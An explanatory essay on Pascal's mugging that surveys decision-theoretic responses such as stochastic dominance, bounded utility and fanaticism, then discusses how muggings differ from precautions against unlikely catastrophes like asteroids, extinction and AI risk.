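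Stochastic dominance is a good backup when expected value can't rank the options. A St. Petersburg game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on has the same infinite expected value as one with prizes of 3, 5, 9 and so on, but the second game dominates the first because it pays 1 more at every step. In principle, Pascal can make comparisons like this even if de Blanc's theorem leaves all his options without a finite expected utility.

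### How uncertainty about the world adds constraints

Tarsney mainly argues that dominance rules out far more than it seems to. Consider a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Doing nothing gives a better chance of causing no death, so the gamble doesn't dominate it. But suppose the person choosing cares about the total value in the world and is very unsure what that total is apart from this choice. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty.

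For any total *x*, the gamble helps the world reach *x* if the background falls short by up to two lives and the gamble succeeds. It prevents the world from reaching *x* if the background is above *x* by less than one life and the gamble fails. Success and failure are equally likely, so the gamble improves the chance of reaching *x* if the background is more likely to fall in the first range than the second. The first range is twice as wide, so it is more probable for every *x* if the probability is spread thinly enough that neighbouring totals are about equally likely. The gamble then gives a better chance of reaching every total, so it dominates doing nothing.

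It may seem odd that the value of distant galaxies should affect a choice that can't affect them. Tarsney answers with a story about Methuselah, the only conscious being who will ever exist. Methuselah can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500, and either choice seems reasonable. Then he learns that a box will afterwards add or subtract a random number of years, typically around 10,000. Neither option now guarantees him 100 happy years, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching that total or any other. It is hard to see what reason he would still have to take the safe option.

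The conclusion depends on the tails of the background distribution, meaning how quickly the probability falls towards extreme totals. Tarsney needs tails that are exponential or heavier, so that there is a limit to how many times likelier one range of totals can be than the next range of the same width. A normal distribution has no such limit. With a normal background and a standard deviation of 1,000 lives, the gamble to save two lives loses its advantage for totals about 480 standard deviations below the mean. Totals that extreme are very unlikely, but dominance requires an advantage at every total.

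There are good reasons to expect heavier tails. Tarsney notes that nobody knows an upper limit on the size of the universe, and that under one prior cosmologists have proposed, the probability density of a volume *V* falls only as *V*^(−5/3). People who are unsure which distribution is right should average the candidates. Far enough out, the heaviest tail determines the average, so any positive credence in a heavy-tailed distribution makes the average heavy-tailed.

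A Cauchy distribution resembles a bell curve, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and therefore no expected value. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that our evidence about humanity's future supports a similar distribution. If so, ranking options by expected total value implies that no real option is ever better than any other. The published version, *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), discusses risk-weighted expected utility as a possible remedy but doesn't endorse it. Dominance can still rank options when the background uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, as the box does in Methuselah's case.

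### Where the long shots become optional

A larger prize can't make up for too small a probability. Paying the mugger can raise the chance of reaching any total by at most 10^−16, whatever he promises. Losing the wallet lowers the chance of reaching a total by the probability that the background lies within 1 util above it. If that probability is greater than 10^−16 for even one total, paying doesn't dominate keeping the wallet.

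Tarsney calculates figures for a background with a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of its middle. The gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving several people. The Laplace distribution in the table has exponential tails, which are the lightest tails his argument allows.

| Lives the gamble might save | Chance needed for higher expected value | Chance needed to dominate (Laplace) | Chance needed to dominate (Cauchy) |
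|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% | 26.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% | 0.95% |

For the ordinary gamble, dominance is nearly as demanding as expected value. For the longer shot, a person may decline until the chance of success is at least 12 times the level at which expected value favours it. When the number of lives rises from 2,000 to a googolplex, the chance required under the Laplace distribution stays at about 0.30%. The Cauchy distribution has heavier tails, but it raises the required chances somewhat because, with the same 95% range, it is more concentrated near the middle.

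These thresholds apply to the combined probability of reaching a given total, so splitting a risk into pieces doesn't change them. Pascal's threshold follows from how uncertain he is and what he stands to lose, so he doesn't have to pick it himself. His credence only has to fall below the threshold and stay there, even if it doesn't shrink in proportion to the promise.

But the threshold falls as the background gets wider. With a Laplace background whose scale is *b* happy days (the distance over which the density falls by a factor of about 2.7), giving up one happy day for a vast promised reward dominates refusing once the probability that the promise is kept exceeds about 1/*b*. If Pascal cares only about his own life and *b* is 5,000, the threshold is about one in 5,000, and he may ignore a promise he gives a credence of 10^−16.

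An altruist who adds up everyone's happiness has much more to be uncertain about. He is required to pay Bostrom's mugger once *b* exceeds about 10^16 happy days, or 400 billion lives of 25,000 days each. Tarsney considers a range of a billion lives a conservative minimum for our uncertainty about the total value of the universe, and expects the true range to be much larger. He would accept that the altruist has to pay, because he thinks the case for avoiding dominated options is much stronger than our intuitions about long shots.

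Switching to the squared rule or the median rule wouldn't help this altruist. He would still have to pay if he applied either rule to the total value of the world, because both rank a dominating option higher against such a background. He can refuse by lowering his credence, but with a background of 10^20 happy days he would have to lower it to about 10^−20.

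## Does every rule that refuses the mugger give up something else?

Limits on value, thresholds and the median rule all have odd consequences, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that no rule can avoid them all. Their argument starts with a story about a man who accepts a long series of trades.

### The devil's trades

A man on his deathbed has no afterlife to look forward to. God gives him a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by a tenth of a percent. After an hour and 50,000 swaps, the man has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and he dies that night.

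Pascal could make the same trades with his wallet, which is worth one happy day. After 36,823 trades, his chance of winning would be just under 10^−16, about the same as his credence in the mugger, and the prize would be 10^36,823 days. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the wallet.

Pascal therefore has three options. He can accept the last gamble, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. He can refuse one of the trades leading to it, which they call timidity. Or he can deny that "better than" is transitive.

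Changing the factor of ten doesn't help him. If he refuses a trade because the prize is too small, the devil can offer a larger one. To keep refusing, he has to say that at some point *no* finite increase in the prize would make up for losing a tenth of a percent of his chance. The cut does have to be the same fraction each time, because if the cuts kept shrinking, his chance might never fall below one half.

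The argument gives less support to the offer in Bostrom's dialogue. If 36,823 trades took the prize from one day to 10^18 days, each trade would raise it by only 0.11% while cutting the chance by 0.1%. Few people would find those trades obviously attractive. The argument still shows that *some* promise is worth the wallet at a credence of 10^−16, and the mugger can easily promise 10^36,823 days instead.

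### Where the earlier rules stop

Most of the decision rules that Pascal has tried so far take one of the first two options:

| Pascal's rule | First trade he refuses | Chance of winning when he stops |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility without a limit | None | 10^−16 |
| Squared risk-weighting without a limit | None | 10^−16 |
| Expected utility with a limit of a million utils | 8th | 99.3% |
| Median rule | 693rd | 50% |
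| Ignoring probabilities below 10^−15 | 34,522nd | Just over 10^−15 |

With a limit of a million utils, Pascal stops at ten million days and would not accept another 0.1% risk for any larger prize. With the threshold, he can make 34,521 trades, so he refuses the mugger but gives up his day for a chance only about ten times better than the mugger's. Under Tarsney's dominance rule, none of the trades counts as an improvement, so Pascal may stop wherever he likes.

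Beckstead and Thomas give a case in which success is unlikely from the start, so one cannot defend refusing a trade by saying that Pascal already has something very valuable and that even a small extra risk of losing it is serious. Suppose someone who refuses such trades prefers a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however large. Now suppose the raffle changes so that winning saves 10,000 lives, except that in 1% of wins a fault reduces the number to 999. This is surely better. After a second change, winning saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if the fault occurs. After 1,000 such changes, winning saves 10^1003 lives, or none if the fault occurs, which is a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number. Anyone who keeps the original preference must reject at least one of these changes, although each saves only one fewer life if the unlikely fault occurs and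 ten times as many otherwise.

If Pascal denies that "better than" is transitive, he can approve of every trade and still prefer his wallet to the last ticket. But then his preferences go in a circle, like those of Gustafsson's trader, who paid to get back what he started with. If he could choose from all the tickets at once, he would prefer another to whichever one he picked. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to reject transitivity, though they think their argument is a fair reason to take the idea more seriously.

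### Why doubting the mugger avoids the choice

The devil's tickets have known chances of winning, but Pascal has to judge how likely the mugger is to keep his promise. The mugger can reproduce the ladder only if Pascal's credence falls by no more than about a tenth of a percent each time the promise grows tenfold. In Bostrom's dialogue it doesn't fall at all. But if his credence falls as fast as the promise grows, the trade gains him nothing. A leverage penalty ensures this when other people's lives are at stake. Pascal can therefore accept all of the devil's trades and still refuse the mugger.

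This also means that a fanatic doesn't have to pay. Fanaticism implies that some prize is large enough to justify paying at a *fixed* probability of 10^−16, but not that the probability stays fixed as the mugger raises his offer. Whether it does depends on evidence and priors, not on the ladder.

Pascal still has to choose one of the three options when he knows the odds, as in the fair lottery with 10^16 tickets. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that our dislike of long shots may come partly from doubts about whether our evidence is reliable or whether someone is tricking us, which people tend to have when the stakes are enormous. Cases with known odds rule out those doubts, and Beckstead and Thomas say that taking the gamble might then be reasonable.

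### Can Pascal always refuse?

Someone who rejects fanaticism could hold that rationality requires people to refuse long shots, or only that it permits them to. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues against the fully general version of the requirement. On that version, a sure gain is always better than a small enough increase in the chance of a better outcome, whatever the two outcomes are and however likely the better one already was.

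Suppose that for Pascal the sure gain is one happy day, which is what he gets by keeping his wallet, and the small increase is anything up to 10^−16. Tarsney's proof uses a list of prospects in which every state is equally likely. With only three states, the list would look like this:

| Prospect | Days in state 1 | Days in state 2 | Days in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
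| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each row adds a day in every state and takes four days away in one of them. With 10^16 states instead of three, each step gives Pascal a sure extra day in return for a 10^−16 chance of a huge loss. Under his rule, he should prefer each new prospect to the one before, but after 10^16 steps he is certain to have one day fewer than at the start.

He can't also prefer the first prospect to the last without going in a circle. The rule therefore conflicts with three principles taken together:

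1. Preferences must not go in a circle.
2. If one outcome is better than another, getting the better one for certain is preferable to getting the worse one for certain.
3. Every outcome could be at least slightly better.

For threats, the third principle becomes that every outcome could be at least slightly worse. None of the principles requires unbounded utility, since each improvement can add less utility than the last.

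Tail discounting and a limit on value are both compatible with these principles, so neither can require Pascal to refuse in every situation. Suppose his limit is a million utils and he is almost sure of 10^18 happy days, with a 10^−16 chance of getting nothing. One more day on top of 10^18 is worth practically nothing to him, so he would give up his wallet to remove that risk. In Bostrom's story he has no such prospects, so he can refuse without contradicting himself. Tarsney's proof does not apply to refusing only in cases like this.

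Tarsney describes a rule that always refuses the mugger. An agent following it compares two prospects at each point of their distributions and prefers the one that is better at almost every point, however much better the other is at the rest. This leads to circular preferences. The circle could be so long that an exploiter might need 10^16 trades to profit from it, which makes the flaw less alarming in practice, but Tarsney still considers it a serious drawback. He also considers treating all outcomes above some level as equally desirable, such as all worlds with at least a trillion long and happy lives, but finds that implausible.

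He concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should allow gaps in their preferences. In the table, Pascal might prefer A to D but have no preference between neighbouring rows. If he chooses B over A, he treats B as at least as good as A, and he does the same for each later choice. Once he reaches C, he has committed to ranking C at least as high as A. Since he prefers A to D, he must now prefer C to D, so he refuses the last trade. In the full version, he could take the sure day almost 10^16 times before his earlier choices committed him to refusing it.

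This lets Pascal keep his wallet in practice without circularity. But since the gaps leave both choices open, he can't say that paying would have been a mistake. Two people with the same beliefs and values might also have to choose differently because of what they chose before. Tarsney admits that the only reason he gives for preferring this view to fanaticism is that fanaticism is counterintuitive, and that he hasn't answered the positive arguments for fanaticism.

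### The case for paying

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) makes several such arguments. He first questions the intuition that a tiny chance of a huge prize can't be worth giving up a sure good, since people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If we tend to treat 1% as zero, our confidence that 10^−16 can be ignored is weak evidence that it can be. Beckstead and Thomas add that nobody can really imagine prizes that grow without limit.

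The charge is fair, but it also weakens the case for paying. Our sense that 10^20,001 days are vastly better than 10^20,000 is also an intuition about huge numbers, and the ladder relies on it thousands of times. Wilkinson also mentions that people overestimate the probability of things that come easily to mind, such as a story a mugger has just told them.

Wilkinson's next argument concerns scale. Suppose Pascal refuses to give up one util for any prize at a given probability. He might still give up a smaller amount. With a limit of a million utils, for example, he would give up as much as 10^−10 utils for the mugger's promise, but he would refuse if the loss and the prize were both ten billion times larger. Wilkinson finds this inconsistent, because the structure of the choice is the same. If Pascal instead won't give up any amount, however small, then there must be two almost identical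 probabilities such that even an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one, which looks just as arbitrary. A defender of bounded utility can reply that the first complaint assumes that value has no limit, or that people shouldn't become more cautious as the stakes rise.

Wilkinson's Indology Objection is harder to answer. Suppose an altruist would refuse the mugger if he knew the total happiness in the rest of the world, whatever it was. If he is unsure enough about the total, paying can stochastically dominate refusing, as in the example of Methuselah's box, and then he has to pay. Wilkinson imagines that the uncertainty is about life in the ancient Indus Valley. Years of research could settle the question, and the altruist knows he would refuse whatever he discovered. Yet he must pay until he does the research. For Bostrom's offer, the uncertainty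 would have to cover hundreds of billions of lives, so distant galaxies are a better example than the Indus Valley.

Wilkinson concludes that it is better to accept fanaticism than these consequences. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue that effects on the far future matter most in many of our decisions, regard fanaticism as one of the strongest objections to their view. They reply, in part, that perhaps we should be fanatical on balance, and they cite Wilkinson's paper in support.

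Wilkinson's argument is about moral value, so it applies more directly to a mugger who promises to save strangers than to Bostrom's, who offers Pascal a longer life. Monton argues that people live only once, which Wilkinson finds more persuasive when only one life is at stake. He replies that in morality many people make separate gambles, and enough of them will eventually succeed. This reply is weaker as a defence of paying muggers, because their promises all depend on magic. Wilkinson doesn't recommend paying them either, since he hopes to escape muggings by taking better account of strategic behaviour.

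### What the person who pays gives up

Fanaticism also leads to paradoxes that don't depend on expected utility theory. Beckstead and Thomas show that any fanatical view allows a generalized St. Petersburg game. For any first prize, fanaticism implies that there is a second prize so large that a one in two chance of it is better than the first for certain. There is also a third prize so large that a one in four chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A single gamble that offers all these chances is then better than every prize it could give.

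Suppose Pascal has a ticket for such a game and a friend has a ticket for a separate draw. Whatever the friend wins, Pascal would rather have his own unplayed ticket than those winnings. Yet before either draw the two tickets are equally good, so he can't prefer his own yet, even though he knows he would prefer it whatever he learned about the friend's. Wilkinson holds the same kind of inconsistency against people who refuse to pay, so that inconsistency can't be a decisive reason to pay.

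Infinite rewards cause another problem. If any tiny chance of a large enough finite prize is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas show that, with one further plausible principle, a fanatic (someone who accepts that premise) should always prefer the higher chance of an infinite reward, whatever finite rewards are at stake. Bostrom's mugger has "strictly finite" powers, so he has little to offer a fanatic. If keeping the wallet gave a fanatical Pascal even a slightly better chance of eternal bliss, he should refuse 10^18 days, or even a googolplex of days. The mugger could change Pascal's mind by promising eternity, but the choice would then be a version of Pascal's original Wager.

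A forum post, *Why I'm a fanatic*, replies that such results reflect the strangeness of infinite quantities and affect many views equally. The first claim has some support from a proof by Goodsell, which Tarsney cites, that a consistent theory can allow unbounded utility and keep many of the core principles of expected utility theory, though not the version of independence that covers infinitely many outcomes. The second claim is overstated. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the timid theories they examine, including bounded utility and tail discounting, avoid both problems.

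## How does a mugging differ from preventing an unlikely catastrophe?

By 2013 Yudkowsky regretted having invented the name. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he complained that people had started using it for the feeling of being mugged when a charity describes enormous stakes, even when its chance of success isn't supposed to be small. He argued that Pascal's Wager is a bad argument because the probability is low, and that high stakes don't make a probability low. When XiXiDu (2014) asked LessWrong readers *What do you mean by Pascal's mugging?*, the highest-rated reply objected to using the name for anything with a very low probability and a very high impact.

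The label "mugging" matters because people who apply it to preventing some catastrophe feel entitled to ignore the catastrophe, just as Pascal may keep his wallet. But pilots, voters and astronomers also act on small chances of large effects, and hardly anyone thinks they are being tricked.

### The chance of disaster and the chance of preventing it

A catastrophe can be likely even if nothing you do would prevent it. In a story from the post *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. Everyone knows the chance of disaster is 50%. Suppose a stranger in an alley says that the coin will land heads if you give him your wallet. The high chance of disaster doesn't make him any more believable, and whether to give him the wallet depends on the chance that doing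 so would change how the coin lands.

A disaster can also be very unlikely but largely preventable. Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, puts the chance of a planet-killing asteroid hitting the Earth at between one in a million and one in ten million per century. With eight billion people alive, that is 800 to 8,000 expected deaths per century, not counting future generations. A programme that could find and deflect such an asteroid would prevent most of them.

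The chance that one gift averts a catastrophe is roughly the product of three numbers: the chance that the catastrophe would otherwise happen, the share of that risk the whole effort could remove, and the gift's share of the effort. Suppose these are 1%, 10% and one in a million. The gift then has a one in a billion chance of averting the catastrophe, which is worth eight lives if eight billion people would have died. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% should value the gift at 0.8 lives. Lewis sometimes hears people say that working on a one in 1,000 risk would be falling for Pascal's Wager. He replies that a smaller risk makes the work proportionally less promising but doesn't justify dismissing it out of hand.

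A commenter on the post about the coin added that the right probability to use depends on who is choosing. When a whole society is deciding what to do, each person's share doesn't matter, and the charge of Pascal's mugging fails if the risk is high and the society could greatly reduce it.

### Possible marks of a mugging

Five features might distinguish Bostrom's alley from ordinary precaution:

| Feature | The alley | A vote | Asteroid detection | Work on extinction risk |
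|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one person makes the difference | 10^−16 | About one in ten million in a large election | Well below one in a million | Disputed |
| Evidence besides the claimant's word | None | Past results and polls | Craters and telescope surveys | Good for some risks, thin for others |
| Stake chosen to beat a stated credence | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
| Opposite effect about as likely | Nearly | No, if the voter can judge the parties | No | Depends on the project |
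| Enough effort would probably succeed | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

The size of the probability is a poor guide by itself. Lewis suggests that nobody should worry about muggings when the chance is one in a million or more, and shows that people sensibly act on smaller chances. An airliner's engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. One pilot's briefing before take-off can reduce that risk only slightly, yet nobody thinks the pilot foolish for giving it. In an election with *n* voters, the chance of casting the decisive vote is between 1/*n* and 10/*n*, which is below one in a million once *n* passes ten million. A commenter on Lewis's post observed that such a low chance shouldn't put anyone off voting, because in an election ten times larger, a vote is about a tenth as likely to be decisive but affects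 ten times as many people.

The probability also depends on how many actions one counts as a single choice. Lewis estimates that crossing a road without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about eight in a million. Someone who did it once a day for 50 years would have about a one in seven chance of injury. He therefore suggests that a risk shouldn't be dismissed as a Pascal's mugging if its probability reaches one in a million under at least one reasonable way of grouping the actions. Paying the mugger fails this test because even a lifetime of payments would almost certainly achieve nothing.

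The same commenter thought a better test was whether solid evidence supports the probability. If good astronomical models gave a new asteroid survey a one in a trillion chance of averting extinction, he would accept that figure without adjusting it. Karnofsky's adjustment is similar in that it shrinks rough estimates much more than precise ones.

A stranger's word can still count as evidence. A commenter on *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* imagines a park with an apple tree that anyone may pick from. A man says that he is a Matrix Lord, that the apples are his, and that he will create and kill 3^^^3 people if you take one. Most people would take an apple anyway. If he had said instead that the gardeners sprayed the tree with poison that morning, they would leave the apples alone. They have only his word in both cases, but they know from other sources that gardeners spray trees and that some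 sprays are poisonous.

Work on extinction risk does less well by this standard. Another of Lewis's readers said that estimating the chance that a year of his research would prevent a catastrophe meant multiplying about five rough guesses. If each could be ten times too high, the product could be 100,000 times too high. A third reader warned against debates in which someone claims a 1% chance of disaster and two counterarguments lower it to 0.1% and then 0.01%. If the critic has five more arguments as good as those but no time to give them, the estimate should be nearer one in a billion.

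Bostrom's mugger asked for Pascal's credence and then named a number large enough to beat it, whereas nobody chooses the size of an electorate to win an argument. Appeals to the far future can be closer to the mugging. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) discusses Bostrom's estimate that there could be 10^52 future lives of 100 years each if people learn to travel between solar systems and emulate human brains in computers. Even if the estimate has a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk of extinction by 10^−20 would be worth 10^30 lives. Anyone who answers every doubt about a project by pointing to this figure is arguing as the mugger did. A simple check is whether the project still seems worthwhile when we count only people alive today. The gift in the earlier example passes, because its eight lives include nobody from the future.

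We can apply the reversal test again by checking whether the opposite effect is equally likely. If a voter is 55% sure which party is better, subtracting the 45% chance of helping the worse one leaves a tenth of the vote's full value. That is a large discount, but the vote would be pointless only if the two chances almost cancelled out.

The last feature is whether more effort would eventually succeed. Yudkowsky has argued that each contributor to any large project with a single goal has only a small chance of making the difference. He thinks such a project resembles Pascal's Wager only if the *whole* project has a tiny chance of success and its supporters use the size of the prize to shut down further discussion. A reader of Daniel Kokotajlo's series *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities* (2018) similarly starts to ignore chances of averting extinction when humanity couldn't "buy" enough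 of them to have a reasonable hope of surviving. For example, $70 billion would pay for ten million grants of $7,000. If each grant had an independent one in ten million chance of preventing extinction, their combined chance would be about 63%. If each had a one in a trillion chance, it would be only one in 100,000. If all eight billion people gave the mugger their wallets, the combined chance would be less than one in a million even if each wallet had an independent chance of 10^−16.

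Being unable to raise the odds through extra effort comes closest to what people seem to mean by a mugging, but Kaczmarek's warlord, who will release her medicine if it snows, is an exception. Extra effort can't make snow more likely, yet her offer is still worth some pocket change.

### Balfour's pint

Balfour wrote a version of the mugging that is much harder to distinguish from precaution. A man in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint and hands him extracts from published work by Bostrom, Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead. Pascal checks them online and accepts that the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. If a billion people are alive at any given time, about ten quadrillion (10^16) people could live in that time.

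The mugger then says that a secret organization is about to release a disease that will kill everyone. The brewery that makes Pascal's ale also develops vaccines, and nobody else is close to a cure. It needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, and no other pub sells its beer. Pascal thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the plague is real and, if it is, a one in a million chance that his pint will make the difference. The pint therefore has a 10^−15 chance of saving 10^16 lives, so it saves ten lives in expectation.

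Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out later anyway, and puts the chance at 99%. The mugger divides the expected number of lives saved by 100 and gets a tenth of a life. At 20,000 days per life, that is 2,000 days, although the dialogue says 200. The true figure should be somewhat higher, because the calculation ignores everyone who would live between the plague and a later extinction. Pascal buys the pint, which on these figures saves lives at £20 each, compared with $2,000 each for the bednets in Wilkinson's example.

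One could say that Pascal's credence is too high. If all eight billion people met such a man every day, a credence of 10^−15 would mean that one of the men was telling the truth about once every 340 years, which seems too often. But Pascal would have to lower his credence roughly a hundredfold before the bednets became the better use of his money, and it is hard to see what evidence he could use to decide whether the right interval was 340 years or 34,000.

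The mugger also avoids some of the usual signs of trickery. His story contains no magic, and he took the number of future lives from published research before Pascal stated any credence. But the research supports only the size of the stake, and Pascal still has only the man's word that a pint will save humanity. A charity that cites good estimates of humanity's future has likewise shown only that the future matters, and still needs evidence that its own work will help.

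In the second half of the dialogue, the mugger says that he won't need to bother Pascal again, because the future of humanity will now mug him at every moment. Every action slightly changes the risk of extinction, and even the smallest change outweighs any ordinary consideration. Pascal will have to choose shops, routes and even words by their effect on that risk, and might have to commit murder if that had the higher expected utility. When he begs for a way out, the mugger suggests that he stop maximizing expected utility. Pascal is outraged, the mugger says he was joking, and Pascal leaves for church to maximize expected utility "the old-fashioned way".

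A good maximizer might not follow this advice, because he would compare the pint with other ways to spend £2. Suppose £1 billion of real vaccine research would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. Pascal's £2 would then lower it by 2 × 10^−15, twice as much as the pint does. He could also put the hour he spends inventing stories about two shops toward something with better evidence behind it. This gives Pascal a reason to stop buying drinks for strangers like the man in the pub, but it doesn't answer Balfour's larger point, because reducing the risk of extinction still outweighs nearly everything else Pascal cares about.

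### Does refusing the mugger mean refusing longtermist projects?

Kokotajlo begins with two people who each ask for $5. One, a traveller, wants it to save 10^10^10^10 lives in another dimension. The other works for an organization that tries to prevent human extinction and admits that $5 is very unlikely to make the difference. The case for the second request is longtermist, meaning it rests mainly on effects in the far future. If we should obviously refuse the traveller, must we refuse the organization too?

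In his first answer, he compares the traveller's offer and the organization's request with a gift to a malaria charity. A child saved by a bednet might grow up to invent a way into other dimensions and rescue 10^10^10^10 people there. That is absurdly unlikely, but perhaps no less likely than the traveller's story, so the traveller has given no reason to prefer his offer. The same child might also grow up to prevent human extinction, but an organization working directly on the problem is much more likely to do so, so this argument doesn't count against giving to it.

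Kokotajlo admits that this isn't enough, because nothing guarantees that the traveller's chance and the child's cancel exactly. He thinks the real problem is the one in de Blanc's theorem, that no action has a well-defined expected utility.

Some solutions to that problem would rule out longtermist projects and some wouldn't, depending on the figures. If the chance of preventing extinction is below one in a trillion and we ignore all chances that small, he says, spending money on preventing it is no better than wasting it. A limit on value can have a similar effect. If creating 10^40 happy lives is only 10^10 times as good as saving one, a chance below one in a trillion of creating them is worth less than a hundredth of a life, and the malaria charity does better. He concludes that it is equally naive to say we should prioritize preventing extinction however small the chance of success and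 to call longtermists victims of a mugging.

His main defence is that longtermist projects "shelter within the herd" of ordinary behaviour. He puts the chance that one vote will decide a US presidential election at about one in ten million, and the chance that a seat belt will save your life on a 100-mile drive at about one in a million. Engineers spend years designing reactors that lower the yearly chance of core damage from about one in 100,000 to one in ten million. If longtermist projects have similar chances, they are hard to dismiss without also dismissing these precautions. A critic who thinks the chances are far smaller disagrees about the facts, not about decision theory.

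Kokotajlo adds that intuition can't tell a very small chance from an absurdly small one, so he recommends comparisons. His example is a plan to convince the US President that you are God by pointing at a patch of lawn three times and having a meteor land there each time, which he gives about a 10^−66 chance of success. (He overstates the Earth's surface area by a factor of about 12,000, so the chance should be nearer 10^−54.) Anyone tempted to give a research project a 10^−60 chance should ask whether it is really less likely to succeed than a plan like this.

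Kokotajlo himself raises an important difference between the two groups. Millions of people wear seat belts, so belts save lives every day. Humanity can't go extinct repeatedly, so we can't count how often precautions against extinction work. He replies that the difference depends on how we group decisions, since trillions of decisions have raised or lowered the risk of extinction. That is true, but the case for seat belts is so convincing because we have a record of crashes with and without them, and counting those decisions doesn't give us a similar record for extinction.

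He also thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if helping ten billion people were almost ten billion times as good as helping one, while helping 10^40 people were only 10^12 times as good. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the simple curve for bounded utility, with its limit at the value of 10^12 lives, gives those figures without any sudden bend. That limit still wouldn't rule out longtermist projects, since a one in ten million chance of saving 10^40 lives would be worth 100,000 lives.

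### The dispute over AI risk

People have argued most about whether work on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe counts as a mugging. The journalist Dylan Matthews argued that it does in a 2015 Vox article, quoted in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021). People he met at a conference had told him that even a tiny chance of reducing AI risk was more important than global poverty, because 10^52 future people were at stake. He replied that one could use this logic to defend just about anything. In a 2021 interview listed on the Effective Altruism Forum's page about the thought experiment, the science writer Tom Chivers called AI a plausible existential risk but said he felt as if he were in a Pascal's mugging.

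Supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did make the argument that Matthews attacked. Karnofsky (2016), who rejected it, recalled that most of those he had met told him the institute's goal was so important that even "an infinitesimal chance of success" would make it the best charity.

Wiblin (2015) replied in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response* that most people working on the problem don't think this way. They believe their chances of affecting the outcome are "not infinitesimal", and compare them to those of a voter in an election or an extra researcher looking for a cure for malaria. Both accounts could be accurate, since an organization's donors may have worse reasons than its staff. The charge is fair against anyone who relies on the size of the future to make up for any probability, however small. It doesn't apply to someone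 who claims a modest but real chance, though they have to defend that estimate.

The story about God's coin illustrates why an estimate of the danger alone isn't enough. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* is another version of the post that tells this story. One of its readers said that the people he knew who wouldn't donate to AI safety already accepted this point, but thought the chance of improving the outcome was too low. Another asked how large the chance must be to justify devoting a whole career to it, when seat belts and insurance require so little sacrifice. A greater sacrifice does call for a larger expected benefit, but it doesn't turn a poor bet into a mugging.

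The programmer Bram Cohen, in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, objects that the opposite stories are just as plausible. AI might bring about utopia, in which case people should build it as soon as possible. One of Lewis's readers imagines a case in which advanced AI is so far off that safety research now could as easily do harm as good, by helping to build more powerful systems or by sending the field in the wrong direction. These are reasonable worries about particular projects, but to dismiss all such work, a critic would have to show that the harm is about as likely as the benefit, and telling an opposite story isn't enough to show that.

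### Which ways out also dismiss ordinary precaution?

Several replies to the mugger still allow for ordinary precautions against unlikely catastrophes. A leverage penalty makes little difference when a decision affects only a few people, and good evidence can overcome it when a decision affects many. A policy of refusing threats doesn't rule out asteroid detection either, because a reputation for giving in to threats doesn't make an asteroid strike more likely.

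Rules that change how much small probabilities count are riskier. The table uses Kokotajlo's estimates for seat belts and votes, and assumes that the two candidates are otherwise equally likely to win:

| Rule | Seat belt on one 100-mile drive | One vote | Bostrom's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore states below one in 10,000 | Ignored | Ignored | Refused |
| Ignore states below 10^−15 | Counts | Counts | Refused |
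| Ignore the tail below one in 10,000 | Ignored | Counts | Refused |
| Squared risk-weighting | Counts double | Counts in full | Refused |
| Median rule, one choice at a time | Ignored | Almost always ignored | Refused |

Under these rules, a precaution can be not worth taking on one occasion but worth taking over a longer period, as with Buffon's daily risk of death. The driver in *Some thoughts on fanaticism* would wear a seat belt if he considered a 500-mile journey as a whole, but he never fastens it because he decides before each mile that the risk in that mile is too small to matter. Similarly, a one in 100 risk of extinction per century is a one in 5.2 billion risk per minute, according to the Forum's page.

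The vote still counts under two of the rules because the better candidate already has a good chance of winning. Tail discounting depends on the total chance of a result at least that good, which is about 50% whether or not you vote, so the extra one in ten million counts in full. The mugger's promise doesn't count because Pascal has no other chance of 10^18 happy days. Preventing extinction is like voting in this respect if humanity already has a reasonable chance of surviving. This fits Kosonen's view, described in a summary of her paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, that discounting small probabilities protects people from muggings without undermining longtermism.

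Under squared risk-weighting, unlike expected utility theory, the value of a small increase in humanity's chance of surviving depends on how high that chance already is. If humanity has a 90% chance, the rule gives the increase 1.8 times its ordinary weight. If humanity has only a 1% chance, as Balfour's Pascal believed, the same increase gets a fiftieth of its ordinary weight. Someone who follows the rule would therefore do less to save humanity the worse its prospects were.

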